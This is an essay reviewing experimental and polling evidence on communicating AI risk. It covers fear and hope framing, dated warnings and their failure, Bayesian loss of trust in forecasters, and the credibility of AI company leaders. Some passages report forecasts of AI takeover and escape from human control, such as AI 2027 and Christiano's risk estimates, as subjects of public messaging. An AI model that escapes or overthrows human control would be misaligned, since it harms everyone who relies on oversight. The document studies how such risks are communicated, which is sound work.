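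Of the 248 samples, 89 read messages that used the word "death". These messages had an average effect of 0.16 on the day people saw them, compared with 0.34 for messages without the word. The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance, but its direction fits Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people avoid reminders of their own mortality.

### Climate messages about damage and about policies

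About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health, where readers can usually do something themselves. In 11 comparisons on the environment and social problems, with 2,228 people, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. AI risk is probably more like environmental problems than health problems, because the remedy is a policy and one person's effort makes little difference.

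The climate study most useful to AI campaigners is *Fighting climate change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022). The researchers surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries that produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. They randomly assigned respondents to watch a video about the damage climate change would do in their own country, a video explaining three climate policies, both videos, or neither, as a control group. The policies were a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to people in cash, and a green infrastructure programme.

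The video about damage did not significantly change people's views on climate policy. The video about policies raised support for those policies and related ones, as did the two videos together. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report in *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* that the policy video raised support for the carbon tax with cash payments by 0.33 standard deviations in the United States and 0.39 across the 20 countries. These effects are several times the 0.06 for frightening environmental messages, although the outcomes measured differ.

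This is probably because respondents already accepted that climate change was a problem. In every country, at least three-quarters agreed that it was important and that their government should fight it. People who were more concerned were not significantly more likely to support particular policies. Support varied with whether people thought a policy would cut emissions and be fair to poorer households, and whether they expected their own household to gain or lose. American opinion on AI looks similar, with 91% calling guardrails important. If the parallel holds, explaining what a specific AI bill would do will build more support for it than describing the danger in another way.

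The policy video didn't test efficacy alone, because it also explained who would gain and who would pay. Viewers who learned that they would get a cheque under a carbon tax had a reason to like it that was unrelated to the climate, and a rule on AI testing offers no such payment. Support for a carbon tax also had more room to grow than support for independent AI safety standards, which 86% of Americans already favour. A pause in AI development, or a licence requirement for building large models, may be a better comparison, because fewer people support these rules and people probably find it harder to picture how they would work.

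Some evidence suggests that beliefs about effectiveness also matter in real votes. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of a Nevada vote on a renewable electricity requirement. The study found that voters were fairly responsive to how effective they thought the policy would be.

Emotion alone had less effect in a recent American experiment. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) recruited parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a dry policy document describing two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate action and one without. Another read the same content as an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050. A third read a letter from their own child in 2050 that included the child's name and home town.

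The letters made parents feel more for future generations, but support for a package of climate policies didn't measurably change. The estimated effect was −0.01 points for the stranger's letter (interval −0.20 to 0.18) and −0.05 for the child's (−0.25 to 0.14). The share of parents who gave a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity was 3 to 4 points higher than in the control group, which could easily be chance. The letters also made the good future seem less likely. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned to test that as a main hypothesis, but Witte would have recognised the problem that a message can stir people's feelings while weakening their belief that things could turn out well.

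The result needs some caution. Following their published plan, Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the people who opened both versions of the future, which left 1,654 of the 2,422 who had passed the quality checks. The control group had 659 people, but the two letter groups had only 515 and 480. Some people may have dropped out because a letter bored or upset them, in which case the groups would differ in more than what they had read.

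Asking people to write may raise policy support more than giving them something to read. Powdthavee and colleagues mention an earlier test of climate messages in 63 countries, in which writing a letter to future generations was among the most successful ways to raise support. Ashkinaze and colleagues got a similar result when people wrote about what their own lives would be like after a satellite attack.

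Some climate campaigners have stressed the jobs, cleaner air and stronger communities that climate policy might bring. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* describes two experiments with 1,664 Americans that compared these justifications with the usual one about reducing climate risk. None of the alternative justifications reliably raised support, either overall or among people sceptical about climate change. Most people had presumably heard all of these arguments before, and it is hard to change people's minds with arguments they already know. Fewer people have heard a detailed argument for any particular AI rule, so framing may have a larger effect on support for AI rules, at least for now.

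### An Oxford experiment on AI

The closest thing to a test of fear and hope in messages about AI extinction is a University of Oxford master's dissertation by someone who goes by Johanna on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article on AI risk.

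Everyone then rated the danger on a scale from 1 to 7 and answered two policy questions modelled on earlier polls by Rethink Priorities. One was about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the other was about a six-month pause in some AI development.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | Beliefs and feelings that went with it |
|---|---|---|
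| Perceived risk of extinction | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid; finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Believing regulation would work; finding the article credible; feeling afraid |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most | Feeling afraid (more support); feeling hopeful (less support) |
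| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly | Either emotion |

The effect on perceived risk was largest at the extremes. In the control group, 2% of people gave the danger the top score of 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

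Witte's model suggests that the fear article would provoke a defensive reaction, because it described a huge threat and offered no remedy. Its readers did find it less credible than the other articles, which looks like a mild reaction of this kind. But on average they became more supportive of a regulator than the control group, and the article raised support for a pause more than any other. One possible explanation is that the survey itself offered a remedy. It asked people who had just read that AI could kill everyone whether they wanted an agency to prevent it, so they weren't left helpless. People who read a frightening newspaper article aren't asked such a question afterward.

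The hope article produced the highest average support for a regulator. Its readers felt more confident that regulation would work, and Johanna attributes part of the effect to that confidence. This would match what the climate study suggests, but the differences in support between the three articles were not significant. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two articles is about 0.16 standard deviations, and the true difference could well be smaller than that. The experiment is not good evidence that hope wins more support for a regulator than fear does, or that the two work equally well.

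Johanna also acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, had difficulty choosing the right statistical analysis and had only one summer for her first study of this kind. She asks readers to interpret the results with caution. In a reply to her post, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out that she used only one article for each tone. If the hope article was better written, readers might have trusted it more for that reason.

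The third column of the table is weaker evidence than the second. Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings or beliefs people had after reading them, so those who felt afraid or thought regulation would work may have been inclined to support a regulator anyway. The survey by Bullock and colleagues also found tentative evidence that people who think governments have the power to regulate AI are more willing to slow it down. Both results suggest that believing rules can work matters for support, but neither shows that a message can create that belief. The four-group design, which varies a warning and an explanation of a rule separately, would test whether it can.

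Such an explanation can be short. One of Goldwert and Vlasceanu's climate messages was a quiz that asked people whether sharing a video or giving money to activist groups could help fight climate change, and told them whether they were right. It also described successful campaigns and explained how contacting public officials can advance climate policies. An AI version could describe how safety inspectors ground a faulty aircraft, then ask readers what inspectors would need to take a faulty AI system out of use.

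### Hope for safety measures and hope for AI's benefits

Hopeful messages about AI can raise hope for safety measures or for AI's benefits. An engineer who describes how outside testers could catch a dangerous model before its release gives people a reason to require testing. If a chief executive says that AI will cure cancer, people may see a reason to hurry instead.

Johanna's hope article, which was about safety measures, raised support for a regulator, but people who felt more hopeful were less keen on a pause. This makes sense, since stopping development seems less necessary if you believe experts are making good progress on the problem. A campaigner who wants strict rules should probably say that safety measures could work if the government required them, and avoid implying that they are already working.

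Another experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, looked at hope for AI's benefits. In May 2024 the researchers randomly assigned American adults to read either only a definition of AI (the control group, 1,330 people) or one of two invented news articles of just over 400 words. The benefits article (829 people) described better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personal tutoring. The risks article (877 people) covered the same subjects negatively, warning for example that students might never learn to write properly. People answered on seven-point scales.

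The benefits article made people 0.40 points more positive about AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, while the risks article made them 0.80 points more negative. The risks article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points. The benefits article had no significant effect on this, although the researchers had predicted that it would lower support.

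Hope for AI's benefits did not measurably weaken the demand for regulation in this study. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a fall the study could have missed. The 0.21-point rise from the risks article had a p-value of 0.008, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 points. The benefits group was nearly the same size, so its non-significant result means the true effect was very unlikely to be a fall of more than about 0.3 points. A smaller fall remains possible, and one of 0.2 points would be enough to cancel the rise from the risks article.

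Other evidence suggests that positive messages reduce support for regulation to some extent. They did so in an experiment about AI's effect on the environment. A German experiment with 862 people found that an article about AI's progress raised trust in AI compared with one about its risks, and Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trust AI products are less likely to support slowing its development. The question in the *Science Communication* experiment was also easy to agree with. Someone can be thrilled about AI tutors and still call federal regulation important, and many optimists in the Annenberg survey want more of it. The *Science Communication* experiment didn't measure support for a pause, which enthusiasm for the benefits seems more likely to affect.

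The risks article also changed readers' views of science, which bears on efficacy. Readers became 0.22 points less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem and more inclined to think that it creates new ones. Their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications rose by 0.31 points. Both changes may look like gains to someone who wants a slowdown, but the first is a loss for someone who wants the public to trust technical safety tests, because those tests also come from scientists.

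Dario Amodei's September essay used both kinds of hope, beginning with the diseases AI might cure and later setting out a plan for outside evaluators. No experiment has tested the effects of those two parts on readers separately. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a similar mixture, advising researchers and advocates to move away from stories of "inevitable harms" and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The first half of that advice agrees with the research on efficacy, since people have no reason to support a rule against harms they believe are inevitable. Describing the good that AI could do is riskier for anyone who wants strict rules.

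## Warnings with a date attached

Campaigners also have to decide whether to put a date on a warning, either a specific year or a number of years from now. Some expect a near date to make a danger feel close enough to act on, while others fear that it makes people give up. If the date passes and nothing happens, people who heard the warning may trust the next one less.

### Hearing a deadline

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report that many news outlets described as giving the world 12 years, until 2030, to start bringing temperatures down before it reached a tipping point. Critics of this message, including some who wrote the report, thought it would cause despair.

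Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the critics' prediction in an experiment described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people from an online panel to three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action. Another read an article that mentioned the deadline but rejected it, arguing that action helps at any time. The control group read nothing.

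People who read the deadline article saw climate change as a more severe threat than the control group did, and more strongly supported making it a government priority. They also felt more able to act on it, both individually and collectively. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of disengagement. People who read the article rejecting the deadline also felt more able to act, but their support for political action was not significantly higher than the control group's.

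The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any article about climate change. Comparing the two articles directly would better show what the deadline added. One raised support significantly and the other didn't, but that isn't enough to show that their effects differed.

The climate deadline was also a date for action, so people who believed it could infer that there was still time. Most AI dates are forecasts of when something will happen. People who hear that "AI could take over by 2029" can't infer how long governments have to prevent it. A campaigner could add a deadline by naming the last year in which a rule would still help. This should do more to convince people that rules can work, but it adds a second date that could turn out to be wrong.

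### Years left or a calendar year

A journalist can write that England may run short of water "by 2040" or "within 20 years". Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, examined 24 years of online news articles about climate change and found that 93% used the calendar year. They then randomly assigned people to read about the same threat with one wording or the other.

| Threat | Wordings compared | What people did | Years left | Calendar year |
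|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon becomes a savannah | In 41 years, or by 2064 | Rated how long that felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 | 2.17 | 2.46 |
| Andean bears die out | Within 40 years, or by 2063 | Rated how long that felt, from 1 to 7 | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| Drought displaces 700 million people | In 7 years, or by 2030 | Clicked on a phone notification | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Andean bears die out | Years left, or by 2062 | Chose a bear charity over a sea turtle charity | 54% | 41% |

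The notification test is the most realistic because it involved 23,035 users of a news app who were free to ignore the notifications. Stating the number of years left brought about six more clicks per thousand notifications.

The effect seems to be specific to bad news. When people read that the bears would still be thriving in 40 years, the wording made no significant difference to how long that period felt. When people imagined receiving $3,500, most thought "in 5 months" sounded like a longer wait than the name of the month.

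Tetik and Faro measured attention and the choice between two charities, so their results don't show that either wording raises support for a law. The threats in their studies were 7 to 41 years away, while many AI warnings concern the next one to five years. The wording may matter less for these warnings, because a reader in 2026 can easily tell that 2029 is three years away.

A warning that counts the years left also goes out of date. Someone who watches a 2026 video in 2028 will still hear that there are "three years" left. A calendar year is probably better for a book or film, and the number of years left is probably better for a speech or notification.

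### Dated warnings about AI

At least one experiment has tested dated warnings about AI, and the dates made little difference. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each of these groups was given a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

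According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three warnings taken together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology. Earlier dates generally didn't raise it more than later ones. None of the dates changed support for limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggested that people found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

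The near dates may not have alarmed Americans because many already expected powerful AI by 2026. In a 2023 survey of American adults, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was two years away and superintelligence five, excluding people who said these would never come. AI researchers gave much later dates that year. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 of them, who collectively put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. But the public's expectations don't explain why a date of 2060, which should have reassured people, alarmed them instead.

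The 2060 result may also be due to chance, since Menon and Zhang compared three dates on several questions. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them was about 0.11 standard deviations. A near date could have an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

Support for policies may have stayed flat more because the warnings were about jobs than because of the dates. *no rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three earlier experiments in which Zhang raised people's awareness of automation without giving a date. This did not increase support for policies to prepare workers either. People in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups rarely connected their own jobs with politics.

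Menon and Zhang appear to have run the only experiment so far on dated AI warnings. They did not cover takeover or extinction, or ask participants about testing requirements or a pause. Their results give campaigners a reason to doubt that a near date will win support for policy, but the climate experiment suggests the opposite. Neither experiment used the kind of warning that AI scientists were giving in late 2026.

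### When the date passes

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of catastrophic climate change dating back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed uneventfully. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their research, reports that about 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and later ones put it 21 years ahead.

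Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can make the public distrust the underlying science, and Fischbeck compares this to the boy who cried wolf. They counted forecasts and measured how visible those forecasts were online, but did not measure trust. A direct test would tell some participants, chosen at random, that a scientist's earlier deadline had passed without the predicted disaster, then ask all participants how much they believe her next warning. It would also vary whether her first forecast admitted uncertainty.

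They also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty appeared less often in online search results. Admitting doubt may have made these forecasts less newsworthy, or the difference may reflect who made them. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. One of the most certain forecasters was Prince Charles, whose statements would have attracted coverage however he worded them.

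A failed forecast may damage the reputation of the forecaster alone or of the whole field. Gavin (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on a climate scientists' blog, recalls two researchers who confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve. Other climate scientists, including Gavin, criticised the claim for having no physical basis. Such public criticism may help audiences blame the forecaster rather than the field, if they hear it.

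### How much trust a quiet deadline should cost

A small calculation shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. If he is, the predicted disaster is as likely as he says, and if he isn't, it has a 2% chance. The deadline then passes without the disaster.

Suppose 50 of 100 such forecasters are reliable, and all 100 give a 90% chance of disaster. The deadline would pass without disaster for only 5 of the 50 reliable forecasters, compared with 49 of the 50 unreliable ones. Only 5 of those 54 forecasters are reliable, so by Bayes' rule the listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the forecasters had each said 20%, the deadline would pass without disaster for 40 of the reliable ones, and trust should fall only to 40 in 89, or about 45%.

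The listener can also work out how seriously to take each warning. When she first hears a 90% forecast, she should estimate the danger at 46%, halfway between 90% and 2%. The table shows two forecasters who repeat the same warning each time a deadline passes without the predicted harm.

| | Forecaster who says 20% | Forecaster who says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Danger as the listener sees it, first warning | 11% | 46% |
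| Trust after one quiet deadline | 45% | 9% |
| Danger as the listener sees it, second warning | 10% | 10% |
| Trust after two quiet deadlines | 40% | 1% |
| Danger as the listener sees it, third warning | 9% | 3% |

A confident forecaster's first warning alarms people four times as much as a cautious forecaster's. By the second warning, the two forecasters have the same effect, and by the third the cautious one is more persuasive. Confident forecasts might suit a campaigner who expects a single vote next year, but not one who expects a decade of debate.

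Real listeners won't follow this calculation exactly. Many will forget the date or not notice when it passes. Others will have heard only the date, not the probability, and will judge a 20% forecast as if it had been a 90% one. If a warning persuades governments to act and so prevents the disaster, it may later look like a false alarm.

Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people can only see forecasts of the end of the world fail, because nobody would be left to credit a correct one. They advise forecasters to "think small" and make frequent predictions about nearer events, with the uncertainty stated. For example, suppose a reliable forecaster's small predictions come true 80% of the time and an unreliable one's 40%. A listener who starts out 50% confident that a forecaster is reliable should be 89% confident after three correct predictions in a row.

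### The record of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried something like this in *AI 2027*, a scenario with many predictions that people could check within months. Kokotajlo could also point to his earlier forecasts. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had foreseen chip export controls and AI training runs costing $100 million.

The main prediction of *AI 2027* is that during 2027 AI systems go from doing most of an AI research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. In one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030. The scenario's title gives only one year, but Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario, launched it with an Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

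In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They had predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, they judged that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and by July they had raised this to about 75%.

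*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which they published in August, put it at 70–90%. It also recorded errors in the scenario. China had not consolidated its AI projects as described, and the largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI.

The forecasters who helped estimate the scenario's dates had been more sceptical. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) conceded that many details of the story, which had seemed far-fetched, had come close to what happened. In the scenario, for example, an AI trained to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Still, the update's author moved the forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

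Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, and they moved their dates later and then earlier again. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than the two had expected.

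In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now thought it had.

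### How the revisions reached the public

Newspapers covered the move to later dates in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, makes a forecast sound like a scheduled event that has been postponed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the forecasters' old most likely year with their new median.

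A forecaster's most likely year and her median year can be far apart. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, because that is when the total first passes 50%. If her median later moves to 2030, a reporter who compares that with 2027 will tell readers that her forecast moved by three years, when it moved by only one.

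The authors admitted that they had not reported their old medians prominently, which made the mistake easy. They had put the year in the title, and most people who hear of a scenario never read its footnotes. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, many people will say that the scenario failed, even though its authors' medians were later than 2027 when they published it. A 2027 without superhuman AI would count against their forecast of November 2026, though, unless developers had deliberately slowed down.

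Political opponents can use any missed date. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bolt (2026) used Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiology jobs to argue against AI pessimists in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall.

A listener who followed the whole record would reach a different conclusion. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, expected far too little progress, as did the public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only company leaders mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many accused him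 of falling for company hype. His own estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

The comparison with climate apocalypses therefore fits AI badly so far, because AI's abilities have mostly advanced faster than forecast. But Todd scored forecasts of AI progress. A forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will escape human control, so a good record on progress should raise trust in their dates more than in their account of the danger.

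Precise forecasts can be judged this way. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. The post still gave the company some credit for making a prediction, and asked for sharper definitions and intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

### Christiano's three years

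Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. He opened his lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and no human could stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible, and hoped governments would lower it. He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

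A week later, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slowed down.

So he offered probabilities, a definition and a condition, which is roughly what Rode and Fischbeck recommend. The headlines left out much of this, though Constantin's headline kept the 10%. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described the lectures as ringing a "three-year alarm bell". Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gave the one-in-three chance in the interview's introduction but used the title "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government".

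The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said", goes beyond the numbers from the first lecture. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he gave a takeover even odds only if nobody slowed down. Within three years, the chance of a takeover that kills many people must be lower than the chance of a takeover alone.

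If there has been no takeover by November 2027, the version of the warning that people remember will affect what they conclude. In the Bayesian example, someone who heard "10%" should lower her trust in Christiano from 50% to 48%. Someone who took the headlines to mean a 90% chance of disaster, which Christiano never claimed, should lower it to 9%.

Three quiet years should lower trust in a 50% forecast from 50% to 34% by November 2029, but only if companies have kept developing AI as fast as they could. If governments slow them down, as Christiano wants, the quiet years will be very weak evidence about his judgement, though people may still blame him for a false alarm.

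## Technology leaders as messengers

A messenger is the person or institution that an audience believes a message comes from. Some people who hear Paul Christiano warn of an AI takeover will see his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board as a reason to believe him, and others will see it as a reason to distrust him. The problem is greater with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI and have all said that it could be catastrophic. Campaigners who quote these three men are counting on people to find a warning from AI's builders especially convincing.

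### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists usually divide a messenger's credibility into expertise (whether the audience thinks she is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether it thinks she would tell it). A cigarette company's chemist may know more about smoke than a doctor does, but few people would trust him to tell them whether smoking is safe.

In a classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article about nuclear submarines, for example, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Students moved further towards an article's conclusion when they trusted the source. Four weeks later that difference had vanished, because students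 who had trusted the source had drifted back and those who had distrusted it had moved towards the conclusion. If AI warnings work the same way, the speaker's name may strongly affect opinion at first but have very little effect a month later.

Americans rate AI researchers quite differently on the two qualities. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to rate scientists in different fields from 1 to 5 for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. The ratings for AI and for science in general come from February 2025, when 1,716 people answered, and those for climate science come from November 2023.

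| Average rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |

People rate AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. They mostly accept that AI scientists know what they are doing, but have more doubts about whose interests these scientists serve. AI scientists' lowest rating, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

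One way to gain trust is to argue against your own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about how much power the courts should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should be weaker, but when he argued that they should be stronger, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who says that his own product might kill people should be more convincing than a campaigner who says so.

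Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. When she hears a warning, she considers how likely this speaker would be to give it if AI were dangerous, and how likely if it weren't.

| Speaker | Chance he warns if AI is dangerous | Chance he warns if it isn't | Her estimate of the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Company leader who loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 60% |
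| Company leader who gains by warning | 30% | 25% | 23% |

A campaigner would probably warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so a listener learns almost nothing from the warning. Company leaders who lose by warning rarely do it, so their warnings are more informative. For example, if a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and expects such leaders to warn 30% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 60%. But if leaders profit from alarm, and would warn 25% of the time even when AI isn't dangerous, their warnings are no more informative than the campaigner's.

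### Warnings as advertising

Sceptics think AI leaders belong in the bottom row. Some see the warnings as advertising, because saying a system could end civilisation makes it sound powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Others think the leaders want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows*, a blog post, quotes a news report on critics who accuse Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of supporting regulation to keep out smaller challengers. Karpf's objection to Amodei's September essay is related to both arguments. He said Amodei was calling for a slowdown while winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

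The theory that technology leaders' warnings about AI are advertising fits badly with how ordinary people seem to react to them, although investors may react differently. An opinion column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, lists warnings by Musk and Amodei among the reasons the public is uneasy about the industry. In Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one respondent volunteered that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves."

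The theory that technology leaders warn about AI to hold back rivals is harder to dismiss, because a rule can protect both the public and a company's market share. One test is which rules a leader supports. A leader who mainly wants to exclude competitors would probably favour rules that cost small companies more than his own, and resist rules that bind him. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company would bind his own company, Anthropic. His call for a slowdown is more ambiguous, because a slowdown could also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead.

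Leaders can also answer the suspicion by giving something up. When Anthropic wouldn't let the American military use its AI to spy on Americans en masse or to run fully autonomous weapons, the Department of War blacklisted the company and turned to OpenAI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults, recorded between 23 March and 3 April. People across party lines praised the refusal, and some treated the blacklisting as a point in Anthropic's favour. A company that only wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to accept being blacklisted. However, the questioner had just told respondents what Anthropic did, and didn't ask whether the refusal made them believe the company's warnings about AI.

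### Whether people trust the leaders

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Americans trust independent scientists more than AI company executives, though the size of the gap is unclear. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in late May 54% of respondents trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. For chief executives of AI companies, it gives only the shares who answered "a lot" (13%) and "not at all" (34%). Scientists ranked highest, so the combined share for executives of "a lot" and "some" must lie between 13% and 54%. The Network published the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and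 Nvidia.

Asked whose judgement on AI regulation they trusted more, 34% of the same respondents chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40% were not sure. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that frequent users and people who called themselves experts were more willing to rely on AI companies for guidance, as were people who scored badly on a test of AI knowledge.

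Surveys that ask people to tick statements on a list give lower numbers. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 American adults in May, in which 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. The other 88% didn't necessarily disagree, since even the most popular positive statement on the list got only 31%. It is fairer to compare the 12% with the 28% who ticked that untrustworthy people run these companies. Only 13% thought the companies were upfront about the risks of their products, and 33% thought they dismissed or played down legitimate concerns, even after three years of extinction warnings from chief executives.

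Polls about named leaders are rarer. Verasight, a polling firm, asked 2,000 adults about several technology executives on 21–23 April 2026. The results for the three leaders come from Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (all 2026). The table's last column comes from a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of about 1,000 people aged 18 to 34, which TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported in August.

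| | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among those with a view either way | Aged 18–34 who trust him to act responsibly on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 48% | 24% |
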